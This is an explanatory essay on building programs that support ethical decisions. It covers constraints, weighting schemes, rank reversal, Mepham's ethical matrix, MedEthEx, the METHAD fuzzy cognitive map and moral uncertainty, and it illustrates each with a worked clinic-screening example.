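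*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) illustrates the same difference with a robot-like agent that has to reach a target near an unsafe area. The agent takes a shorter route through the edge of the area when risk is penalised, but goes round it when safety is an absolute priority. A limit that tolerates a little risk also lets the agent take the shorter route, so a buyer should ask whether a product's "hard limit" is set at zero risk.

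Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, point out that a limit gives no reason to prefer one permitted option to another, and that the best-scoring solutions tend to "bump up against" it. A developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats will usually include the minimum. In the clinic case, a nurse who explains the test for ten minutes and a letter that hides the question in small print satisfy a limit on consent equally well, as long as both count as asking. If the health service wants people to understand what they are agreeing to, it needs a criterion for understanding as well as the limit.

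Someone also has to decide when a limit applies. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) lists consent and privacy among the values that may need to be hard constraints, but notes that in practice constraints may involve probabilities and thresholds. If four patients in a hundred are too confused to consent properly, the program needs a threshold to determine whether the plan passes.

Many people would also break a limit if enough lives depended on it. Woodgate and Ajmeri describe a program, MoralDM, that protects "sacred values" unless one outcome is better by an order of magnitude. Under a tenfold version of that rule, Plan A would need a benefit of about 800 years to beat Plan B. Such a rule is closer to how many people think about duties than a fixed penalty or an unbreakable limit, although nobody has a good argument for setting the threshold at exactly ten.

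A designer can rank duties to settle conflicts between them. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) presents a short program that first rejects any option that breaks a strict rule, unless every option does. It then compares the remaining options on the most important duty and moves to the next duty only if they tie. In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life, while lying breaks the duty of truthfulness. The program selects the lie because protecting life ranks higher. Nobody had to write an exception for attackers, which partly answers McDowell's worry that the list of exceptions would never end.

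But the program records only whether an option breaks a duty. If consent is a strict rule in the clinic case, the program rules out Plan A, and Plans B and C tie because neither breaks a duty. The difference between 80 and 60 years doesn't affect the result. The program does report the tie and leave the choice to someone else, which Drechsler and Plump prefer to an arbitrary tie-break that would look like moral certainty.

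Turning a duty into an ordinary score loses far more. In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) give consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics a weight each and add up the results. They represent deontology by the "moral intention" of whoever acts. In their university admissions example, however, they calculate intention from the applicant's personal statement and research experience, so a duty that should restrict how the university treats applicants becomes part of each applicant's score. Aijaz and colleagues say that other users could reasonably choose different measures, but the university cannot work out what it owes an applicant from any measure of her.

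### Extra weight for the worst off

To give priority to the worst off, a program can count each year that goes to them more than once. The worst-off group's years are already part of the total in the table, so if each of them counts *k* times, the scores are:

- Plan A: 80 + 20*k*
- Plan B: 70 + 10*k*
- Plan C: 15 + 45*k*

When *k* is 2, Plan A still scores highest with 120, against 105 for Plan C and 90 for Plan B. When *k* is 3, Plan C scores highest with 150, against 140 for Plan A and 100 for Plan B. Plans A and C tie when *k* is 2.6. Few people on a health board could say whether a healthy year for a poor villager is worth 2.6 years for someone better off, but the program can't rank the plans without a number, and a designer who hides that number makes the judgement for the board.

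An alternative rule, maximin, ranks plans only by how the worst off fare. It ranks Plan C first and needs no multiplier. But it would rank a plan above Plan C if that plan gave the worst-off group one more year, 46 in all, and everyone else nothing.

Both versions leave out how an inequality came about, which Woodgate and Ajmeri note egalitarians may object to more than the inequality itself. If the villagers are in poor health because the health service closed their surgery, they have a claim to redress that other poor people lack.

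### Virtue as questions

Virtue ethics is the hardest to put into a table. A health director might choose Plan C out of compassion, or because a mobile clinic would bring good publicity, but the row for Plan C contains the same numbers either way. Woodgate and Ajmeri explain that an observer cannot establish that someone has a virtue from one act, or even a series of acts, without knowing the person's reasons.

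Some researchers have tried to define virtues in formal logic, but most tools use questions instead. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) includes a checklist for judging whether an option is "neither an extreme choice nor a mechanical midpoint" and whether it suits the situation. This follows Aristotle, who thought that courage lies between cowardice and recklessness without being halfway. A slider from 0 to 100 would be poorly suited to this kind of judgement. The user can decide that the director's caution is about right for this case, but a score of 70 would add nothing to that decision.

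A designer who wants to include virtue should present it as a question and leave the answer out of the total score. The drawback is that users may focus more on the criteria that have numbers.

### Heuristics as a short decision tree

Psychologists who share Gigerenzer's view of heuristics often arrange them in a fast-and-frugal tree, which asks a few questions in a fixed order and can stop after any of them. One for the clinic case might be:

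1. Does the plan screen people who have not agreed? If so, reject it.
2. Does exactly one remaining plan give the worst-off group at least 30 years? If so, choose it.
3. Otherwise, choose the remaining plan with the largest total.

The tree rules out Plan A and then selects Plan C. Without the second question, it would select Plan B. A member of the public can follow the tree and object to a particular step, which is much harder with a set of weights.

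The order of the questions sets priorities, as weights would, so somebody still has to defend it. The tree also treats a narrow miss of a threshold the same as a wide one. Plan B would win if Plan C gave the worst-off group 29 years instead of 45, and it would also win if Plan C gave them 5. A designer should test a tree on cases just above and just below each threshold and see whether the people affected can accept the difference in results.

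Some moral heuristics shouldn't settle a decision on their own. *Making an Ethical Decision* (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, 2009) uses the publicity heuristic as a late check, in which the user imagines telling a television audience what she has chosen. The heuristic can mislead, as it does for an employer who fears his town's prejudice. A decision tree should therefore respond to a bad answer by sending the plan to a colleague for discussion, not by rejecting it.

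### Mepham's ethical matrix

A program can also set out the considerations and let people weigh them. Ben Mepham, a bioethicist at the University of Nottingham, introduced the ethical matrix in 1994 to help people judge new technologies in food and farming. He adapted principlism, merging beneficence and non-maleficence into well-being. The columns of the matrix are well-being, autonomy and fairness, and the rows are the groups that a decision affects. *Ethical Matrix Manual* (Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, where the rows are dairy farmers, consumers, dairy cows and the natural environment. In this example, autonomy means informed choice for consumers and the freedom to behave naturally for cows.

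A matrix for Plan A might look like this:

| | Well-being | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | Earlier treatment, some false alarms | Nobody asks them | All get the same test |
| Worst-off group | 20 years of healthy life | Nobody asks them either | Many live too far from a hospital |
| Nurses | More work | They have to test people who have not agreed | City staff do all the work |

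The original table did not include the nurses. Once a row is added for them, somebody has to consider whether it is acceptable for the health service to order them to carry out tests that many of them would think wrong.

Schroeder and Palmer (2003), in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, consider this the matrix's main strength. They cite a 1999 European Commission report, which concluded that animal welfare did not seem to have been an issue in the United States' decision on the milk hormone, although the hormone raised cows' risk of a painful udder infection by at least 15 to 45 per cent. A matrix with a row for the cows would have made their welfare harder to overlook.

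Users often score each cell from −2 to +2. Mepham and colleagues call adding up these scores "a serious misuse". The scores are only shorthand for "quite" and "very", the cells don't matter equally, and a harm may count for more than a benefit of the same size. Schroeder and Palmer add that someone who includes principles from several theories but then maximises the total is still reasoning as a consequentialist. Ranking the cells, for example by putting human autonomy above human well-being, also favours one theory over another. Schroeder and Palmer recommend using the matrix to gather the facts, then having the people concerned discuss them and, if necessary, vote.

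That is sensible for a public body with months to decide, but it offers less to a single manager who has nobody to discuss the matter with. Voting is also a problem here because the villagers may be outnumbered and the cows can't take part.

### The Markkula Center's app

The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University went further with an app that lets users calculate a score for an option. According to the university's *Ethics There's an App for That*, the center based the app on a written framework that had been online for almost 20 years. The app's text appears in the center's *A practical tool for thinking through tough choices*. The user lists the facts and the people with a stake in the decision, then uses a slider to rate one option from five perspectives: utility, rights, justice, the common good and virtue. She weights the perspectives by dividing 100 points among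 them, and the app calculates a total. If the total is too low, the app displays a message that the option is "questionable" and that she should modify it or try another.

The user provides every score and weight, so the app cannot force the center's priorities on her. But its arithmetic still reflects a moral position. If she weights all the criteria equally and gives Plan A 0 for rights and 100 for everything else, the plan scores 80 out of 100. If she believes that screening people without consent is never acceptable, she can enter that belief only by putting almost all the weight on rights.

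The order of the steps is also risky. Because the app asks for weights after the scores, a user who already wants Plan A can see that it scored badly on rights and decide that rights matter less in this case. She may not notice that she is doing this. Asking for the weights first would make this harder, but she would then be setting them without knowing how the plans differ on each criterion.

The center seems ambivalent about totals. Kwan, McLean and Raicu (2021), in *Introduction to "A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making"*, write that the framework is not "an ethics algorithm; there is no such thing", and that users have to balance the perspectives themselves. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *But Is That Ethical?* likewise called the app a "pocket Socrates" that asks more questions than it answers. Still, the app ends with a number and a verdict, which makes it an advising system.

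The questions may do more good than the number. A writer for Philadelphia Magazine was impatient with the sliders but was "brought up short" by the page on virtue, which asks whether the option would lead her to act as the kind of person she wants to be. That is one user's reaction, and only an experiment could show how common it is.

### What a weight buys

The three criteria in the clinic case must be on the same scale before they can be combined in a weighted sum. A common method scores the worst plan on each criterion 0 and the best 1, with the others placed proportionally in between. Plan B's benefit of 80 is halfway between 60 and 100, so it scores 0.5. Plan A's 20 years for the worst-off group scores (20 − 10) / (45 − 10), or about 0.29.

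| Plan | Benefit | Worst off | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Plan C provides 60 years of healthy life, and it scores 0 for benefit only because the other plans provide more.

Depending on the weights, any of the three plans can win:

| Weights (benefit / worst off / consent) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
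| 0.4 / 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.60 | B |
| Equal | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.67 | C |

With the weights in the top row, a large enough benefit outweighs consent. The 40-year difference between the worst and best plans is worth 0.6, so each year is worth 0.015. Consent is worth 0.2, or about 13 years. A board member who gave consent a weight of 0.2 because it "matters somewhat" has agreed, probably without knowing it, to ignore consent whenever doing so gains more than about 13 years and nothing else changes.

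With the weights in the middle row, a plan that ignores consent would need 50 extra years to make up for it, more than the whole range of 40. Under this method, any weight above a half would prevent such a plan from beating one that respects consent, because it could never collect enough points elsewhere. But the weight works like a limit only when at least one plan respects consent. If every plan ignored it, the program would recommend the best of them without flagging the problem, whereas a real limit would leave the list empty and the health service would have to look for another plan.

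Equal weights are no more neutral than the others. They make consent count as much as 40 years of total benefit, or 35 years for the worst-off group, only because those happen to be the gaps between the best and worst plans.

*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government guide, warns against setting weights by importance alone. In its example, a family choosing a car rightly thinks safety very important, but if all the cars are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly helps the family choose. Analysts should instead use "swing weighting", which means asking how much the move from the worst option to the best matters on each criterion. For consent, they would ask how many years of healthy life would make up for not asking people. A deontologist may refuse to answer, and the designer should take that refusal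 as a sign that consent belongs among the limits.

"It depends" is another useful answer. According to the Government Analysis Function's guide, a weighted sum is valid only if the trade-off between two criteria stays the same regardless of a third. Someone might say that a healthy year counts for less when the health service gained it by deceiving the patient, which would break this condition. This is Dancy's point about reasons that change with the case.

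### How removing a losing plan can change the winner

Suppose the board settles on weights of 0.4 for benefit, 0.3 for the worst off and 0.3 for consent. Plan C scores 0.60, Plan B 0.50 and Plan A 0.49. Then the health service's lawyers rule out Plan A. Plan A was last, so removing it should make no difference.

The program rescales the scores for the two remaining plans. Plan B now has the greatest benefit and scores 1 on that criterion, while Plan C still scores 0. The other scores don't change. On the worst-off criterion, Plan C has 1 and Plan B has 0, and both plans have 1 for respecting consent. Plan B wins with a total of 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.7, against 0 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for Plan C.

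Analysts call this rank reversal. Plan B provides 20 more healthy years than Plan C. While Plan A was on the list, those 20 years were half of the benefit scale and gave Plan B an advantage of 0.2. Without Plan A, they are the whole scale and give Plan B an advantage of 0.4. The program now values each healthy year twice as much, although nobody on the board has changed their mind.

This matters a great deal for limits, because they remove options. The program recommends Plan C if it draws its scales before applying the consent limit, and Plan B if it draws them afterwards. The user would see the same weights and limit on the screen either way. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* tells analysts to discard options that fail a minimum standard before scoring the rest, so a program that follows this advice but keeps its old weights will have this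 problem.

Swing weighting solves this problem if the board resets the weights. The gap in benefit has fallen from 40 years to 20, so its weight should fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The gap for the worst-off group is still 35 years, so its weight stays at 0.3. The plans no longer differ on consent, so that criterion drops out. Plan C then beats Plan B by 0.3 to 0.2, as it should if the board's values have not changed.

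A designer can also fix the ends of each scale in advance, which the Government Analysis Function's guide calls a global scale. If benefit runs from 0 to 100 years and the worst-off criterion from 0 to 50, the same three weights give Plan C 0.81, Plan B 0.68 and Plan A 0.52. Removing Plan A no longer changes the other two scores. But where the scales end is a moral choice. If the worst-off scale had run to 200 years, Plan C's 45 years would have scored much lower, and Plan B would have won by 0.64 to 0.61. The board has to see where the scales end before it chooses the weights, because the effect of each weight depends on the range of its scale.

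### What to show the user

A program that keeps limits separate from scores can show the board which plan it removed and why. It should do this even when the plan would not have scored highest anyway, because the board may want to challenge the limit or look for a version of the plan that meets it. For example, the health service could ask hospital patients for their consent and find that most of them agree.

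The program should also show how much the weights can change before a different plan wins. On the original scales, if consent keeps its weight of 0.3, Plan C wins if the weight on benefit is below about 0.47, and Plan A wins if it is above that. Plan B never wins. A board that is unsure whether benefit deserves 0.45 or 0.5 should not treat the recommendation as settled. Designers can get weights from other sources, such as past decisions or people's degrees of belief in each theory, but a result this close to the threshold would be just as sensitive to small changes in the weights.

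A single total, such as 0.60 for Plan C, would hide all of this. Once consent has ruled out Plan A, the program can skip the weights and show the board that Plan B provides 20 more years of healthy life in total, while Plan C provides 35 more for the poorest people in the region. It can then prompt the board to say which it would rather have, and why.

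## Learning how to weigh principles from decided cases

A health board may be unable to say how many years of healthy life a patient's consent is worth, yet easily say what a doctor should do about a particular patient. Some designers therefore collect cases that people have already decided, instead of asking anyone for weights. A program then searches for a rule, or a set of weights, that gives the same answers.

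### A rule from four refusals

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe two attempts to program an ethical theory. The first, JEREMY, followed the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person and how likely this was. The program multiplied the two estimates and added up the results. The team went on to a second program because most ethicists object that such sums can justify violating someone's rights.

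The team turned to W. D. Ross, a philosopher who in 1930 listed seven duties, including keeping promises and avoiding harm. A stronger duty can override any of them, but Ross offered only intuition for deciding which is stronger in a given case. The team's second program, MedEthEx, infers which duty is stronger from examples. It uses three of the four principles of principlism, leaving out justice, and covers a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker, who cannot force it on the patient, must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

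Each action gets a score from −2 to +2 on each duty. Only 18 combinations can occur in this dilemma, and the team trained the program on four of them. The right answers came from the project's own ethicist and from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. For each duty, the table shows the score for trying again minus the score for accepting, so a negative number favours accepting.

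| What the patient refuses, and why | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| Relief from a passing virus, because of false rumours | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he denies having cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of depression | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

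The program then searched for logical conditions that fit all four answers and none of their opposites. Under the rule it found, one action is preferable to the other if at least one of these is true:

- it leads by at least 3 on autonomy;
- it leads by at least 1 on non-maleficence and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy;
- it leads by at least 3 on beneficence and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy;
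- it trails by no more than 1 on non-maleficence, 3 on beneficence and 1 on autonomy.

The rule for this dilemma is simple enough for a nurse to remember. The nurse should try again if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any avoidable harm or to the loss of a large benefit. Otherwise, the nurse should accept the refusal.

Anderson and colleagues chose this form because they thought simple weights could not express how the duties relate, and their examples support this. Weights give the right answer in the antibiotic case only if three times the weight on autonomy exceeds four times the sum of the other two weights. In the chemotherapy case, the sum of the other two weights must exceed the weight on autonomy. No set of positive weights meets both conditions. In these cases, a fully autonomous refusal overrides the other duties, while a less autonomous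 one is weighed against them.

The rule gives an answer in all 18 cases, but someone must first do the hardest part, which is deciding whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous. The rule is also a guess where the program had no examples. Its last condition allows a deficit of 3 on beneficence, although the case behind it had a deficit of only 2, because no example ruled out the larger deficit. The team would correct such a guess when a counterexample was found.

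Anderson and Anderson later built GenEth, which works out principles for other fields through a dialogue with ethicists. They checked the principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", in which ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 questions. The method still depends on experts agreeing with each other, because the program can learn only from cases where they do.

### How METHAD turns a case into a number

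*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a prototype of an adviser meant to handle many kinds of medical dilemma. METHAD advises on whether to carry out a treatment and takes 20 inputs per case. The user describes the patient's health and what will probably happen without treatment, then enters the possible gains and losses in length and quality of life, how likely each is, and how much risk the patient will accept. A slider records whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a better one.

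Other inputs concern autonomy. The user rates the patient's capacity to decide on a four-step scale from "not capable" to "fully capable". If capacity is impaired, the program takes into account any written instructions the patient left and how well they fit the current situation. It can also use the view of a relative or other representative, adjusted for how well that person knows the patient's wishes.

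METHAD processes all this in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 nodes joined by 54 weighted connections. Some nodes stand for facts, such as whether the patient is an adult, and others for principles, such as autonomy. More of one thing leads to more of another if the connection is positive, and to less if it is negative. At each step, the program updates every node by multiplying the values of the nodes that feed into it by the connection weights, adding up the results, and squeezing the total into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. It repeats this until the values settle, then reads off the output node, where 0 means strongly against the treatment and 1 means strongly in favour.

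A much smaller map with invented weights can show the process. Suppose the health service in the clinic case chose Plan B, and the screening finds a tumour in a woman who refuses surgery, although she understands that it would almost certainly save her life. The map has two fixed inputs, the medical benefit and her capacity to decide, both set to 1. Capacity feeds a node for respecting her refusal, with a weight of +0.6. The output node, "operate", receives the benefit with a weight of +0.6 and respect for her refusal with a weight of −0.9. The S-shaped curve is 1 / (1 + e^(−5x)), where *x* is the weighted total.

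Both nodes start at 0. In the first step, respect for her refusal becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−3)), or 0.95. The output also rises to 0.95, because the refusal node was still at 0 and only the benefit counted. In the second step, the total for the output is 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.95, or about −0.26, and the curve turns this into 0.22. A third step changes nothing, so the map's final output is advice against the operation.

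| Step | Respect for her refusal | Operate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.22 |

METHAD's published chart for a similar patient has the same shape, with an early spike from the medical benefit and then a fall as the refusal takes effect. The spike is not meaningful as advice, but a user who saw the chart might think the system had changed its recommendation.

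### Finding the weights

The ethicists on the team helped decide which nodes to include and which to connect. The team set the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates evolution. It starts with random sets of weights and runs the training cases through each set. It then mixes the weights of the sets whose outputs come closest to the right answers to make a new generation, occasionally changing a weight at random. It repeats this until the results are good enough or stop improving.

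The team used 69 cases of the kind that hospital ethics committees discuss, taken from published collections. The right answer for each case, known as its label, was the solution suggested in the collection or, if there was none, the decision that ethicists at the team's institute thought a committee would most likely make. The team had also considered taking labels from court judgments or public surveys. They rejected courts because what is legal is not always ethical, and surveys because they could not convey the detail of a clinical case.

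They trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits. Because the search has a random element, they trained ten models for each split and averaged the results. With outputs of 0.5 or more counted as approval, METHAD matched the labels in 92 per cent of the training cases and 75 per cent of the unseen ones. Its output differed from the label by an average of 0.11 in training and 0.23 in the test.

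The two measures can conflict. An output of 0.45 counts as disagreeing with a label of 0.6, while an output of 0.55 counts as agreeing with a label of 1, even though the second pair is further apart.

A drop between training and test is normal, especially with so little data. The algorithm trained on 46 cases, two thirds of the 69, but had to find the strengths of 54 connections, so it could easily fit the peculiarities of individual cases. The team reduced this problem by adding copies of cases with one value changed, to show the algorithm which details matter. A buyer of such a system should ask whether copies of the same case can end up in both the training and the test set, since that would make the test too easy.

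Agreement on unseen cases also varied a great deal by type:

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and adult consent | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

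Three mental health cases are too few to prove anything, but they are a good reason not to use METHAD on a psychiatric ward. The 75 per cent agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how a cruder method would do. If the labels favoured treatment in two thirds of the cases, a program that always recommended treatment would match 67 per cent of the labels.

### Accuracy when the labels are opinions

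*How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) compares METHAD with programs that look for lung cancer in scans. Those programs can outperform radiologists because their training includes early scans where radiologists saw no tumour but later tests found one. No later test shows that an ethics committee was wrong. A system trained only on committees' verdicts can at best learn to match them, and when a committee errs, the system is scored as correct for making the same error.

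Some of METHAD's labels are the team's predictions of what a committee would decide, rather than actual committee decisions. Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this in *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, describing the model as approximating the answers of "our team of medical ethicists fairly well". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects more broadly that tests built from moral dilemmas use what people say they would prefer as a proxy for what is right.

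The figure can still be useful, since a doctor with no committee to call might benefit from knowing what one would probably say. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept this, and add that a system trained on verdicts from many committees might avoid the quirks of any single committee. But the doctor would need to know how often her own unaided judgement matches a committee's. If she already agrees with committees in nine cases out of ten, a program that agrees in three out of four will mostly mislead her when it disagrees with her.

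Knowing how often ethicists agree with each other would also help. A developer can find out by having several ethicists label the same cases independently. A score of 75 per cent is close to the best anyone could expect if any two of them agree on only 80 per cent of cases, but it is poor if they agree on 98 per cent.

High agreement between ethicists would also be a problem, because it would suggest that the cases are easy. According to IEAI's *METHAD* (2024), a page from the Munich institute that funded the project, the test cases are ones with "a common understanding about the permissible resolutions". Doctors seldom need help with such cases. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues ask whether it would be right to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. They doubt that the trade-offs people accept in easier cases apply to one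 like this, whereas the signs of lung cancer probably look much the same from one patient to the next.

They see more promise in METHAD's visible weights. A committee that disagrees with the program's advice can check whether it gives beneficence more weight than the program does and, if so, has to explain why. This use doesn't require the program to be right, and it is closer to an objection than to advice, although the committee would still see the program's number first.

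### Competent patients who refused

Early versions of METHAD erred in cases where fully competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, with outputs consistently between 0.3 and 0.6 higher than the label. The standard example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Most ethicists hold that doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient will die, and patients have a legal right to refuse.

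Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, attributes the failure to the training cases. Patients usually want treatments that have large benefits and little risk, so in most cases the patient's wishes and the medical benefit favoured the same decision. They conflicted in too few cases for the algorithm to learn which should prevail. In the small map above, this would be like giving respect for the refusal a weight of −0.4 instead of −0.9. The output would settle at 0.75, in favour of operating on the woman despite her refusal.

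The team fixed this by adding variations of cases in which autonomy decides the matter. The fix seems to have worked, since refusal of treatment has the highest agreement in the published results. But the team already believed that a competent refusal is decisive, rather than learning it from the cases. When they saw that the outputs contradicted this belief, they changed the cases until the outputs improved. Another team with a different view of when doctors may override a patient could have added different variations and gotten different advice from the same software.

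This is a reasonable way to do ethics. Anderson and colleagues describe their method as a version of what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, which means going back and forth between principles and particular cases and revising either when they clash. But it undercuts any claim that a system's values come from the data alone. Anyone judging such a system should ask which cases its makers added and why.

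The repair also depended on the type of case being well known. Medical students learn about Jehovah's Witnesses from their textbooks, so the team knew what to look for. A wrong weight on something less familiar, such as a teenager's partial understanding of her illness, could go unnoticed for years.

Extra cases also don't guarantee the right answer, because enough considerations on the other side can still outweigh a refusal. If the small map had one more reason to operate, with a value of 1 and a weight of +0.4, its output would rise from 0.22 to 0.67, even with the corrected weight on the refusal. A designer who is sure that a competent adult's refusal settles the matter should make the refusal a limit that the program checks before it uses the map. MedEthEx needed four cases to find its rule, which already has this form.

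### Leaving out justice

The team left out the fourth principle, justice, because they found no agreed theory of how to distribute medical resources fairly. Libertarians, communitarians, egalitarians and utilitarians disagree about it, and national health systems also differ. Countries' guidelines for allocating intensive care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic varied widely. METHAD therefore evaluates each patient's case separately and leaves questions such as whether a treatment costs too much to the user.

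As a result, METHAD cannot help with the clinic case or choose between two patients who need the last intensive care bed. It could give both patients a score of 0.9, and each score would be correct for that patient considered alone.

Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Automating Justice* that developers cannot set justice aside, because patients already have unequal access to care and a system like METHAD would operate within that inequality. They also want the training data to come from the patients, families and communities affected by the decisions, whereas METHAD's came from ethicists and textbooks.

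They are right in their first objection that leaving out a principle is not neutral, since a program that omits justice behaves as if other patients' needs didn't matter. But they go too far in calling any such system unethical. Many questions that reach an ethics committee, such as whether to follow an old advance directive, hardly involve other patients. A narrow tool can be acceptable if it warns the user when the omission matters, for example when the treatment uses a scarce resource.

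The team's reason for leaving out justice is also weaker than it looks. Ethicists have no agreed theory of how to weigh autonomy against beneficence either, yet METHAD learned those weights from decisions in particular cases. A developer could try to do the same for justice, perhaps using cases from one country's health service. Anderson and colleagues planned to find out whether bioethicists agree about justice in particular cases, even if they disagree about theory.

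### A possible bias towards treatment

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, argue that METHAD is biased towards intervening, partly because its scale has no neutral midpoint. An output of exactly 0.5 counts as approval, but with the S-shaped curve used above, the map outputs 0.5 when the reasons on both sides cancel out. In their own model, which scores the agent, the deed and the consequences separately, a zero means there is no information either way.

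An exact tie must be rare, so the cut-off alone can't cause much bias. The lack of an "undecided" range matters more. The team points out that an output near the middle is a sign that the user should look harder, but their measure of agreement ignores how close an output is to the middle. A program that gave no recommendation between 0.4 and 0.6 would give fewer answers, and a developer could report how often it declined as well as how often it was wrong.

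Coin and Dubljević also object that METHAD counts outcomes twice, under beneficence and again under non-maleficence, while leaving fairness out. This does make the program lean towards consequentialism. It is less obvious that the program favours treatment, as they suspect, because the harms under non-maleficence count against treating. A bias towards treatment would explain METHAD's trouble with competent refusals, but so would a shortage of suitable cases, which is Meier's explanation. A tester could settle whether METHAD favours treatment by comparing how often it wrongly recommends treatment with how often it wrongly advises against it.

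Their most practical objection is that many inputs are subjective, so the advice may depend on who enters them. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often underestimate the quality of life of disabled people. A doctor who makes this mistake could get a lower score for a treatment the patient would value. A hospital can easily check for this by having two doctors, or a doctor and the patient, enter the same case separately and comparing the results.

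### METHAD and language models

Chatbots now offer moral advice without any of these methods. Meier compares METHAD with ChatGPT, using a 2023 test in which Rahimzadeh and others gave ChatGPT the case of a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section. ChatGPT's answers covered the same four principles, including justice, but repeatedly conflated what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. They also treated overriding her refusal for her own health as equivalent to overriding it to save the baby. Meier regards that as a grave mistake, because only the second involves someone else who cannot decide. Like METHAD, ChatGPT went wrong on how much weight to give a competent patient's refusal.

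METHAD and a chatbot differ in what a user can inspect. METHAD gives a number and no argument, but people chose the meanings of its nodes, so an ethicist can read the weights and object to one. A chatbot gives arguments in plain language, but these may not be the reasons that produced its answer. Meier thinks METHAD is better in this respect, and for a single connection it is. But its 54 connections affect each other over several rounds, so reading the weights is a poor guide to what the program will advise in a new case. Meier and colleagues concede that METHAD is more opaque than a good discussion among ethicists.

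Meier also sees METHAD's definite recommendations as an advantage over commercial chatbots, which often list considerations and leave the conclusion to the user. A doctor sometimes needs an answer, but leaving the conclusion open may be an advantage for users who want the software to make them deliberate.

He does not say which kind of tool is better, partly because their different inputs and outputs make a numerical comparison difficult. His ideal tool would give both a precise verdict and a justification in words. Until such a tool exists and is more accurate, he would use both kinds for training and leave real decisions to people. He also warns that later models may not share one model's failings, which is an important caution for a test from 2023.

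A tester could still compare METHAD with a current language model by giving the model the written cases, asking for a number from 0 to 1, and scoring it against the same labels. The tester would need new cases, however, because METHAD's came from published books and the answers may be in the language model's training data.

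## Combining ethical theories that disagree

A program that weights moral principles applies one view of how they compare, whether the weights come from a board or from decided cases. A designer who doubts that anyone has the right view can instead store several theories and assign each a probability of being correct.

Philosophers call the underlying problem moral uncertainty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the facts but not how much she owes to distant strangers. Her credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1.

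Suppose the health board in the clinic case has these credences:

| Theory | Credence | Ranking of the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the largest total benefit | 0.4 | A, B, C |
| Treat consent as a limit, then choose the largest total | 0.3 | B, C, A |
| Put the worst off first | 0.3 | C, A, B |

Credences differ from weights, although a program may use both in the same way. A weight of 0.3 on consent means that consent certainly matters, to that extent, while a credence of 0.3 means that it may well be decisive but may not matter at all. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* argues that utility and equality plausibly both matter in allocating organs, and someone who is sure that both matter needs weights.

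The numbers could also describe a board of ten on which four members hold the first theory and three hold each of the others. Those members are entitled to a fair hearing, but the philosopher Andrew Sepielli has pointed out that theories are not. A rule that is fair to voters is therefore not necessarily a good rule for one person who is unsure which theory is right.

Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, think that what people ought to do depends on which ethical theory is true, not on how confident they are in each theory. They may be right, but a designer who doesn't know which theory is true still has to build a system.

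### Following the most credible theory

The simplest rule is to act on the theory with the highest credence. Here that means Plan A, and the program never has to compare one theory with another.

Unfortunately, the result depends on how finely someone divides the theories. Suppose the board notices that "total benefit" covers two views, one that counts the fear caused by false alarms and one that doesn't. Both favour Plan A, but each now has a credence of only 0.2. The other two theories lead with 0.3 each, so Plan A can't win, even though nobody has changed their mind.

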